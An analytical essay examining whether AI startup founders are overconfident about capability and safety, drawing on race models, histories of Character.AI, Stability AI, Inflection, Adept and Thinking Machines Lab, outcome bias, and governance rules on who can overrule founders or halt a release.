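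Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the danger, but their model can illustrate what might happen if one underestimated it. Suppose racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. In the simplest version of the model, where the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with that research if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 5%. If the true figure is 8% but one firm believes it is 2%, that firm will see no point in an agreement to keep pace, even though the agreement would benefit it.

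The model that deals most directly with differing beliefs is Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Here each developer believes that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Its gain from deploying first, rather than letting the rival do so, is

$$\pi_s V - I + D(\pi_s - \pi_r)$$

where $V$ is the prize, $I$ the cost of deploying, and $D$ the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe. The developer thinks its own system has a chance $\pi_s$ of being safe and its rival's a chance $\pi_r$. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium".

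Suppose the prize for deploying first and the cost of doing so are both $10 billion, a catastrophe would cost the developer $1 trillion, and it rates its own system 80% safe. If it also rates the rival's system 80% safe, deploying first has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should wait. If it rates the rival's system 75% safe, the five-point difference adds a $50 billion premium to deploying first, so it should hurry. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the larger this premium becomes.

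A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has a good reason to go first if it is right. But two developers can't each be safer than the other, so if both reason this way, at least one is wrong. The error is mainly overplacement, though an illusion of control may contribute, because someone who overrates her ability to contain a dangerous system will also overrate how safe it is in her hands. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. These statements aren't enough to establish whether any of the three is mistaken, since one company may be safer than the others.

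Tan also argues that when developers are equally safe, the size of the possible catastrophe doesn't deter them, because both suffer it no matter who deploys. This holds only if the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. It analyzes the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved her forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved her 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised her chance of a setback if she won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on her group.

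Players chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the limit was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. They tended to choose it after the other player did, and when they were behind. A founder who cuts corners could therefore be reacting to a rival rather than misjudging the danger. However, the researchers found these patterns only after they failed to find the effects they had planned to test. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game can't show how people treat harm to outsiders. It also didn't test overconfidence as a competing explanation.

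### The track record on capability and on safety

Bold forecasts about AI have often come true, so a confident technical bet isn't proof of bias. OpenAI's early bet that language models would keep improving as they grew looked reckless to many researchers, but it was right. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By October he said this was true inside Anthropic, though it wasn't yet true of most companies. Elon Musk was clearly wrong when he predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, when it had none in service. There doesn't seem to be a complete record of such forecasts, and a few famous ones can't show how accurate AI leaders are overall.

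A founder who forecasts capability well may still be wrong about safety. Suppose she gives 50 capability forecasts an 80% chance each, and 40 come true. That is some reason to trust her forecasts about capability. But if she also says that each release has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, 50 releases without a disaster are very little evidence that she is right. Even if the true chance were one in 100, she would have a 61% chance of getting through all 50. Her successes could make her overconfident about safety, much as early wins at guessing coin tosses made people expect more wins.

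A forecast about AI capability can also be optimistic while a forecast about safety is pessimistic. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) relayed the company's forecast that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If the company's forecast is right, there is less time to reduce that risk, so the accuracy of its capability forecast is no reason to worry less about safety.

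Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Three years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome whether the three-year risk was 15% or 1%, so it would be weak evidence for either estimate. By contrast, everyone should know by about early 2028 whether AI can do AI research by itself. Christiano wants the public to judge AI companies by behavior and results that outsiders can check. For safety, that means looking at test results, incidents and whether a company delays a release when its own rules require it.

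### Can a small company do this much damage?

A small company may lack the computing power to build the most dangerous systems. Trout reports that xAI's Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, worth roughly $4 billion. At that price, a neolab with $1 billion could buy about 50,000 chips, but would have nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The largest companies have expanded since then. A neolab that uses their methods is therefore unlikely to be the first to build a more capable general model. The danger that Christiano describes also seems more likely to begin at a large company, because running many automated researchers would take a lot of computing power.

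In the 20-developer example, if only five developers can build the dangerous system, the chance that at least one wrongly releases it falls from 64% to 23%. Gan's model assumes that all labs have equal computing power, so its results are also harder to apply to neolabs. A neolab with a small fraction of its rivals' resources wouldn't speed up the race as much as a fourth equal lab would.

But many neolabs, such as Flapping Airplanes, exist because their founders don't want to use the same methods. If one of them finds a much cheaper way to train AI, it could build something dangerous on a small budget, and the argument from computing power would fail when the founder's judgment mattered most. A small company can also start from a capable model whose weights another company has published. Adding new abilities or removing safeguards costs much less than the original training, so the company's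 computing budget is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

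## What do the histories of AI startups show?

The histories of AI startups include huge bets, early warnings and some expensive failures, but each can also be explained without bias, so they can't show whether the founders were overconfident. In three of the five companies below, the founders took jobs at a much larger company instead of raising more money. If this were simply escalation of commitment, we would expect them to have stayed and raised more.

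### Character.AI

Character.AI has faced accusations of serious harm without having the world's most capable model. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded it in November 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there, partly because of safety concerns. Their app let people talk at length with AI "characters", most of which users had created. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion although it had no revenue, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

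The company accepted users from the age of 13, so it was risking harm to teenagers as well as its investors' $150 million. Google's refusal was an ambiguous warning. Shazeer said in interviews that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun, and for most products that would be a fair complaint. The directors and the main investor, the venture firm a16z, could have objected to the release, as could Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Little is public about whether any of them did.

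In February 2024 a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida died by suicide. That August the startup's founders and dozens of employees went back to Google, which reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to Character.AI's technology. In October the boy's mother sued the startup, its founders and Google. Several states then began investigating, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

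Character.ai added protections for teenagers in December 2024. But Kentucky's attorney general later sued over conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, as Oberoi reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026). The company began removing open-ended chats for under-18s in October 2025, a year after the first lawsuit. It settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026.

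The company may have responded slowly because of an illusion of control, if managers believed that each new safeguard would be enough. But the states allege that the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that it posed serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If so, the managers hadn't underestimated the danger, and a better forecast would not have helped. The company also had a financial reason to wait, because teenagers were a large part of its audience. No court has decided between these accounts.

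Character.AI's business was in trouble anyway. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In January of that year it earned about $0.6 million from subscriptions. By August 2026 monthly revenue had reached $5.3 million, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to its chief executive's sworn declaration, described in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

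Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It blamed legal costs in part, but told the court that the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). In December it chose a buyer for the app at just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, while Disney offered $20 million for a license and some legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has not yet held its hearing on the sale, which 42 attorneys general have tried to block, mainly to protect children's data. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) describes the dispute.

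The founders' stubbornness does not readily explain the bankruptcy, because they had left 26 months earlier and the managers who stayed changed course. The managers stopped developing their own general models, adapted open ones instead, cut staff and started selling ads.

### Stability AI

Stability AI bet mainly on computing power. The London company became famous in August 2022 when it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download for free. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the model cost about $600,000 to train. Two months after the release, investors including Coatue and Lightspeed invested $101 million at a $1 billion valuation.

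Forbes reported in March 2024 that the company had been on track to spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on wages and other expenses in 2023, against revenue of $11 million. The combined $153 million was about one and a half times the whole 2022 round. The warnings were hard to miss, since Forbes also reported that the company was already falling behind on its cloud bills in the summer of 2023.

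That October, Coatue wrote to management calling for Mostaque to resign, Bloomberg reported. It blamed his leadership for the loss of senior staff and the weak finances. But Mostaque reportedly held a controlling stake, so investors couldn't easily remove him. He stayed for another five months, during which Intel provided about $50 million. When he resigned in March 2024, he said he wanted to work on decentralized AI. The company survived, with new and existing investors putting in a reported $80 million that June and suppliers reportedly forgiving about $100 million of debt.

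One explanation is that Mostaque overestimated future sales. Another is competition from Midjourney and OpenAI, which sold image generators that were easier to use. Stability's own customers could also run its best-known model for free. People sincerely disagreed about whether giving models away would attract enough paying business. This approach has worked for other software companies, and a founder who put the chance of success at 15% might still have thought the potential return justified the spending.

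The published totals don't show whether this was escalation. To judge that, we would need to know what Mostaque expected at the start of 2023 and what he committed after sales fell short. If most of the $99 million came from contracts he had signed when the prospects looked good, the later bills reflect an early mistake or bad luck. If he signed new contracts in the autumn based on the same forecasts, that would look much more like escalation.

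### Inflection and Adept

Inflection and Adept faced similar costs and decided to stop paying them. Inflection, run by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, had raised about $1.5 billion and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. In March 2024 it announced that a million people a day were using its chatbot, Pi, and that its newest model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and most of the staff joined Microsoft.

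Inflection was doing well technically but was far behind commercially, with little revenue and a rival that had many times as many users. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license, and investors got back a little more than they had put in. The investors had the most reason to object to the deal, but Microsoft was one of them, and Reid Hoffman, another co-founder, sat on Microsoft's board. The price is therefore weak evidence of what an unconnected buyer would have paid. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

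Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept in 2022 and raised about $415 million to build AI that could operate other software. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team moved to Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its general models. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million, enough for investors to roughly recover their investment.

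Both decisions look like the correct treatment of a sunk cost, but a buyer had made it unusually easy to quit. The investors got their money back, the founders got senior jobs, and nobody had to admit that the technical idea was wrong. Suleyman and Luan gave up on financing their plan through a startup, but they continued to pursue it, building the same kind of AI with a larger company's money.

These cases therefore don't show what the founders would have done without an offer. Self-justification and concern for reputation should matter most when quitting looks like failure, and at both companies it looked more like a promotion. Character.AI's founders left in a similar way about five weeks after Adept's.

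### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab raised money before it had anything to sell. Mira Murati started the company after leaving OpenAI in 2024. When reports of a $2 billion first round appeared in April 2025, Garfinkle wrote in *Mira Murati's reported $2 billion 'seed' funding* (2025) that it was not yet clear what the company did. The round closed in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion.

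Investors who shared that doubt could decline to invest, but they had less influence after investing because Murati's voting rights reportedly let her outvote the rest of the board. Employees could leave, and many did. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, two more co-founders and another member of the founding team returned to OpenAI, as Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026). At the time, the company had released one product, Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models.

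Kahn and Goldman give several reasons for the departures besides doubts about the company's plan. Larger companies offered more cash, shares that were easier to sell, and more computing power. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff thought money mattered most, but had also heard of frustration with the product's direction. An employee could leave for money without having lost any faith in the company. If she thinks her shares have a 10% chance of being worth $100 million and will otherwise be worthless, they are worth $10 million to her on average, which is half of a rival's offer of $20 million in cash.

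In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released *Inkling* (2026), its first model trained from scratch, with 975 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the lab admitted that Inkling wasn't the best model available. An overconfident company might have claimed more, though modest claims also suit a product whose selling point is that customers can adapt it.

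By September, Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That was less than the $50 billion it had reportedly sought a year earlier, but more than three times its 2025 valuation. Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reported in early November that the company was still preparing the round, which was now $5 billion, and that a third of the team had left.

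So investors had become more optimistic while many employees had left. Nvidia would supply about half of the new money, as Dina reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). Nvidia also sells chips to AI companies, so it could gain from the deal even if it overpaid. It is too early to call Thinking Machines Lab a success or a failure.

### Bets that looked reckless and paid off

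OpenAI and Anthropic did much of what critics criticize the companies above for doing. They spent far more than they earned, lost senior people and staked almost everything on the idea that language models would keep improving as they were made larger.

OpenAI made this bet in stages. Its first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Each model gave the company evidence about the next. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements suggesting that a tenfold increase in parameters cut a model's prediction error by about 16%, as long as data and computing power kept pace. The pattern held over a very wide range of model sizes.

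So there was a good technical reason to expect a larger model to predict text better. But the measurements couldn't show that better prediction would lead to a product people would pay for, and many capable researchers doubted that scale alone would get very far. Both views were reasonable in 2020, even though the doubters turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a similar bet and has had less time to prove it right. It was also somewhat lucky in its timing. In April 2022 it raised $580 million, mostly from people at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. If FTX had failed a year earlier, Anthropic would have had to find the money elsewhere, though its founders' judgment would have been the same.

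Both companies now earn billions of dollars a year, so their bets have paid off commercially. Whether those bets were good for the world depends partly on risks that haven't been resolved.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In 1988 Baron and Hershey asked people to assess decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. They rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the odds were the same.

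The same mistake is easy to make with AI startups. The table compares their spending with their revenue. OpenAI's figures are those Fortune reported before the company's 2022 accounts were final, Stability's are Forbes's projections, and Character.AI's come from the declaration in its bankruptcy.

| Company | Revenue | Spending | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | $30 million | $575 million | $19 |
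| Stability AI, 2023 | $11 million | $153 million | $14 |
| Character.AI, August 2026 | $5.3 million | about $14 million | $2.60 |

This measure makes the most successful company look the most reckless and the bankrupt one almost prudent. But it is crude. OpenAI was mostly paying to build new models and had Microsoft's backing, while Character.AI's largest cost was computing for a product that had been on the market for four years. An observer could have seen those differences at the time. Still, anyone who cites Stability's losses as proof of overconfidence should explain why OpenAI's losses don't prove the same thing.

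Even a fair reading of outcomes reveals little about bias when most ventures fail. Suppose that 90% of frontier AI startups with realistic founders fail, and 95% of those with overconfident founders. A failure is then only slightly more likely under an overconfident founder:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of founder is overconfident should raise that to 57% after seeing five out of five companies fail, and lower it to 40% if a sixth succeeds. These figures assume that the observer picked the companies before knowing the results. But the five troubled companies above and the successful ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, are all famous because of how they turned out. Few people write about a lab that raised $50 million, spent it sensibly and closed.

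### Records that would allow a real test

Some of the dated forecasts that a real test would need are already public. In December 2018 Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board that year, emailed its leaders that its chance of being relevant beside Google's DeepMind was 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI published the email in 2024. Nobody can score the forecast, because it applied only if OpenAI's resources didn't change dramatically, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019.

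Anthropic made a more testable prediction in a 2023 investor presentation, which TechCrunch obtained. The company expected the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The prediction can't be fully judged yet, but Kahn and Goldman wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built models competitive with the leaders'.

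Presentations to investors are flawed evidence of overconfidence because founders write them to raise money. If a founder promises investors a model in 12 months while her internal plan allows 24, she is exaggerating, but she isn't necessarily overconfident. To tell the difference, researchers would need both the presentation and the internal plan. They would also need the milestones as the company first wrote them, since a company that quietly moves its deadlines can appear to meet them all.

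Board minutes could show who objected, what evidence they had, and whether the founder considered stopping. The bankruptcy declaration is not a substitute. Colin Adams, the restructuring adviser who wrote it, took over as chief executive late in the company's life and was explaining why it had run out of money. For Character.AI, minutes from 2022 and 2023 might show whether anyone estimated the risk to teenagers before the release. But lawyers often keep minutes short in case of a lawsuit, so they may omit these details.

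Researchers should choose the companies by when they raised money, before anyone knows which will fail. Suppose 30 startups each provide ten forecasts at 80% confidence, and 65% of the forecasts come true. If all 300 forecasts were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, and the 15-point gap would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But one failed training run could make all ten of a company's forecasts wrong. In the worst case, the 300 forecasts would provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance. Adding more companies would therefore help much more than asking each founder for more forecasts.

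## Who can overrule the founder of an AI company?

The answer differs a great deal between companies, and for most neolabs nobody outside knows it. On the terms that potential investors saw in 2025, the other directors of Thinking Machines Lab could never outvote Mira Murati. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a separate body can replace most or all of the directors. (Neither is a small startup any more, but their rules are public and make a useful comparison.)

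Super-voting shares let a founder choose the directors, but each director ordinarily has one vote on the board. A founder who controls the shareholder vote but not the board can still lose a board vote, at least until she replaces the directors who opposed her.

### What is known about seven companies

| Company | Who appoints the directors? | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Who can stop a release? |
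|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025 terms) | Not fully public; founding team reportedly holds 100-vote shares | The board, but Murati can outvote it | Not public |
| Anthropic | A trust appoints four of seven; founders control the vote on the other three | A majority of the board | No explicit rule in its prospectus |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all | A majority of the board | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee |
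| Safe Superintelligence, Reflection, Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The Information reported, from documents that potential investors had received, that Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one, giving her a majority. It also reported that her vote would decide whether to accept an offer for the company, whether to fire executives and what to pay them. Since she is the chief executive, the other directors presumably couldn't dismiss her unless she chose not to vote.

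The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each (Garfinkle, 2025, *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*). At that ratio, founders who own 1% of the shares have slightly more than half the votes. With ten-vote shares, they would need about 9% for a majority.

These reports describe the deal while it was still being negotiated. The round went ahead, but neither the company nor its lead investor, a16z, has confirmed the voting terms. Investors can also demand tighter terms in later rounds. The company has since negotiated a much larger round, but it isn't public whether Murati's terms have changed. In June 2026 she argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*).

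Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but a trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. If those four agreed, they could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, against the founders' wishes. The trust can't dismiss him itself, so it would have to persuade those directors or replace them.

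Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust's power over the board grew in steps as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) traces the arrangement to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good, but the lawyers who wrote it had drafted the arrangement and were describing their own client. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

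The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual rule that only independent directors sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The board also has a safety and risk committee with two outside members, but Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

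OpenAI has a clearer rule for overruling its chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but appoints and removes every director. An internal group advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, and chief executive Sam Altman or his designee decides. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025.

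Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they partly supervise themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano, who also serves on the committee, attends meetings of the business's board without a vote. It is uncertain how effective such powers would be in a crisis, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned four days later.

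Hardly anything is public about control at the other four. In July 2026, Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised it access to new chips that would increase its computing capacity about tenfold (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's SSI*). Who can outvote Sutskever remains unknown. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) names Discovery Loop's main investors but doesn't mention directors or voting rights. Reflection, which develops models with downloadable weights, and Ineffable Intelligence don't seem to have disclosed their terms of control either.

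Public records may partly show who can overrule a founder. Ineffable is based in London, and Britain's company register lists directors and anyone with more than a quarter of the votes. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, where anyone can order a copy of a company's charter, which sets out how many votes each class of share carries. The agreements on who fills which board seat usually stay private.

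The four may not have terms like Murati's. One investor told Garfinkle that board control like hers is rare and unlikely to spread, because most investors would refuse it. Another, Greg Sands, had seen something similar in only one other deal in 25 years, at a defense AI startup that same month. Lawyers told The Information that the arrangement was unprecedented but might be becoming more common.

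### Investors as monitors

For decades, the standard account of venture capital was that investors monitor founders. A founder knows more about her company than her investors do, and once she has their money she may work less hard or spend it on herself. Investors therefore pay her mostly in shares, provide only enough money for a year or two at a time, and take board seats. In most startups they eventually gain control of the board and can then replace her.

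*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) collects evidence that investors control boards and replace founders much less often than they used to. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards that investors controlled after the first large funding round fell from 37% to 10%. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders had lost the top job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. The two samples differ, but the gap is large. The proportion of venture-backed companies going public with super-voting shares has also risen, from under 10% to around 30%.

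If monitoring makes companies more valuable, it is odd that investors would give it up to compete for a popular founder when they could pay more for her shares instead.

### Why investors may want more risk than founders do

Broughman and Wansley start with how venture funds make money. In data from one large investor in such funds, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. A fund that makes 20 equal investments, loses 19 completely and earns 60 times its money on the last has tripled its money. The chance of an enormous success therefore matters far more to such a fund than whether a mediocre company returns half the investment or nothing.

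A founder can't diversify in this way, because most of her wealth and several years of her career are in one company. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a startup needs $20 million in two equal rounds. The founder chooses between a cautious and a risky strategy, and luck is equally likely to be good or bad at each of two stages. The table shows the company's final value in millions of dollars.

| Luck at the two stages | Cautious | Risky |
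|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 12 | 0 |
| Bad, good | 25 | 50 |
| Good, bad | 20 | 0 |
| Good, good | 75 | 150 |
| Average | 33 | 50 |

The risky strategy is worth $17 million more on average, but half the time it leaves nothing. The example assumes that the founder will own half of the company at the end and that her satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth. To her, the cautious strategy is as good as a guaranteed $14.6 million and the risky one only $11.7 million, so she chooses caution.

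If investors hold preferred shares and get their $20 million back first, caution no longer protects the founder, so she may as well gamble. The cautious strategy then pays her nothing in two of the four cases and at most a share of $5 million in a third.

This gets investors the strategy they want, but the founder now bears even more risk and may refuse the deal. Paying more for the shares doesn't help much, because it leaves her with a larger stake in the same gamble, and an extra dollar of expected payout is worth much less than a dollar to her. So investors offer to reduce her risk. They let her sell some shares early, promise not to replace her, and find her a buyer or a new job if the company fails. They can't easily write these promises into a contract, so they need a reputation for keeping them. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, has announced that it does not replace founders.

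The example compares two kinds of investor. A monitor can step in after bad luck at the first stage. Stepping in raises the company's value by 10% in those cases, but the founder loses the enjoyment of running things her way, valued at $2 million. A "founder-friendly" investor leaves her alone. The figures are in millions of dollars and slightly rounded.

| Offer | Expected payout | Deduction for risk | Enjoyment of control | Worth to her |
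|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 31.25 | 17.54 | 1.00 | 14.70 |
| Founder-friendly | 30.00 | 17.25 | 2.00 | 14.74 |
| Founder-friendly, with early sale of $2 million in shares | 30.00 | 14.79 | 2.00 | 17.20 |

The monitor offers more money but still narrowly loses. The early sale, which happens only if the first stage goes well, makes the choice easy.

In Broughman and Wansley's theory, nobody misjudges anything. Founders and investors both get what they want, but employees and the public also bear the risk and weren't part of the bargain. The risky strategies they describe include launching unfinished products and neglecting legal compliance, either of which could do more harm at an AI company than at most others.

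### Does the theory explain AI startups?

The example is limited evidence because small changes to its numbers reverse the result. Broughman and Wansley chose the numbers to make the first two offers nearly equal. If monitoring raised the company's value by 20% instead of 10%, the monitor's offer would be worth about $15.6 million to the founder and would beat the plain founder-friendly offer, but not the offer with an early sale.

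Competition among investors may explain much of the change. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, thinks investors neglect governance because they fear losing the next big company. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Jeffrey Gordon call the result a "governance bubble". Broughman and Wansley accept that competition matters, but ask why investors would not simply compete by paying higher prices.

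Founders might underestimate what monitoring is worth. An overconfident founder would see little for a monitor to fix, so she would not give up much control for a higher price. This would produce similar contracts even if she did not fear risk. Looking at what founders ask for could help tell the explanations apart. A founder who fears risk should want to sell shares early and have some protection if she fails, while one who is sure of success should care less about both and more about keeping control.

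Another proposed cause fits neolabs badly, because a first round there can be $2 billion. It is that cloud computing made it cheap to start a software company, so investors could make many small bets and give each one little attention.

Broughman and Wansley predict founder-friendly terms when a company is likely to be either a huge success or worthless, when the founder is essential, and when many investors compete. Neolabs fit all three conditions well. Broughman and Wansley also predict such terms when the founder is especially risk-averse. Neolabs are less certain to fit this condition, because many AI founders have already made a fortune at a previous employer.

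Investors may also think they can get their money back without controlling the company. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that an investor in Murati's company could expect Microsoft to hire the team for a billion dollars or two if things went badly. The investor would recover the original stake, with a chance of owning part of the next Google. That is roughly what happened to the investors in Inflection and Adept. If larger companies protect investors from losses when a startup fails, investors have less reason to supervise it, although the public has no similar protection.

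### The case for founder control

Investors with control make mistakes too. Broughman and Wansley cite the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, who argue that letting a founder pursue a vision others don't share can be valuable. Suppose a founder has good reasons to think a method needs three years, but she can't prove it. Investors who usually judge progress every year or two might stop her after the first disappointing result. If she has control, she can continue, and if she is right, the investors benefit too.

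A founder's control can also protect the public. An investor may want a release this quarter when the founder wants another month of testing. If investors have gained a majority of board seats over several funding rounds, they can overrule her or replace her with someone more compliant. Sands defended Murati's terms partly by arguing that they prevent investors from taking over the board this way. Anthropic makes a related argument in its prospectus, which describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

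Formal control may change little in practice. Justin Stevens of the investment firm Overlap Holdings told Garfinkle that such terms sometimes just formalize the control a founder already has. If most of a neolab's researchers would leave with the founder, a board that could legally dismiss her would gain little by doing so.

A founder can be completely loyal to her mission and still misjudge the odds. A company can protect her from investors and still give the right to overrule her to people who don't profit from a quick release. The trust at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI are attempts at this. But *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three end up resolving conflicts in favor of their financial interests, whatever their legal form.

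It also helps to separate the power to stop a release from the power to insist on one. Suppose a founder would recognize a dangerous model 70% of the time, and an independent committee would recognize it 60% of the time. If only the founder can stop the release, the dangerous model is released in 30% of cases. If either can stop it, and their mistakes are independent, that falls to 12%. But if each wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time, the share of safe models held back rises from 10% to 19%. This arrangement keeps the best part of founder control, since investors still can't force the founder to release something she thinks is dangerous.

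### What corporate law adds

Delaware law lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others, so a vote like Murati's is legal. Directors must act loyally and with reasonable care, but courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision. A founder who is merely too optimistic therefore breaks no rule. Broughman and Wansley conclude that Delaware's courts have little power over how Silicon Valley behaves.

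Several of these companies, including Anthropic and Discovery Loop, are public benefit corporations. *AI Governance*, a page by the investment firm Variant, describes these as ordinary companies with three changes. The charter names a public benefit, the directors must weigh it against shareholders' returns, and the company must report to its shareholders on its progress at least every two years. The company can keep the report private, and no outside body has to review it. Shareholders still elect the board, and a simple majority of them can end the company's public benefit status.

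Public benefit status mainly protects directors who want to give up some profit, which can get them into legal trouble in an ordinary company. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defense that Craigslist's founders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, to keep the site from becoming more commercial. Public benefit status would have given the founders a stronger case. It does much less for people outside the company. Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake, normally at least 2%, sue over how directors balanced profit against other interests, so someone harmed by a model can't sue on those grounds.

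### Lighter duties for companies without revenue

Newer laws on frontier AI require some safety work whatever the founder thinks, but the American ones put their main duties on companies with high revenue, and most neolabs have little or no revenue.

| Law | Who has the main safety duties? | A neolab with $1 billion in cash and no revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations in training and have revenue above $500 million | No |
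| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Yes, after one large training run |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general models that use more than $10^{25}$ operations in training | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller companies that cross the computing threshold have lighter duties, which include publishing basic facts about new models, reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protecting whistleblowers. The law's fines for breaking the safety rules, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

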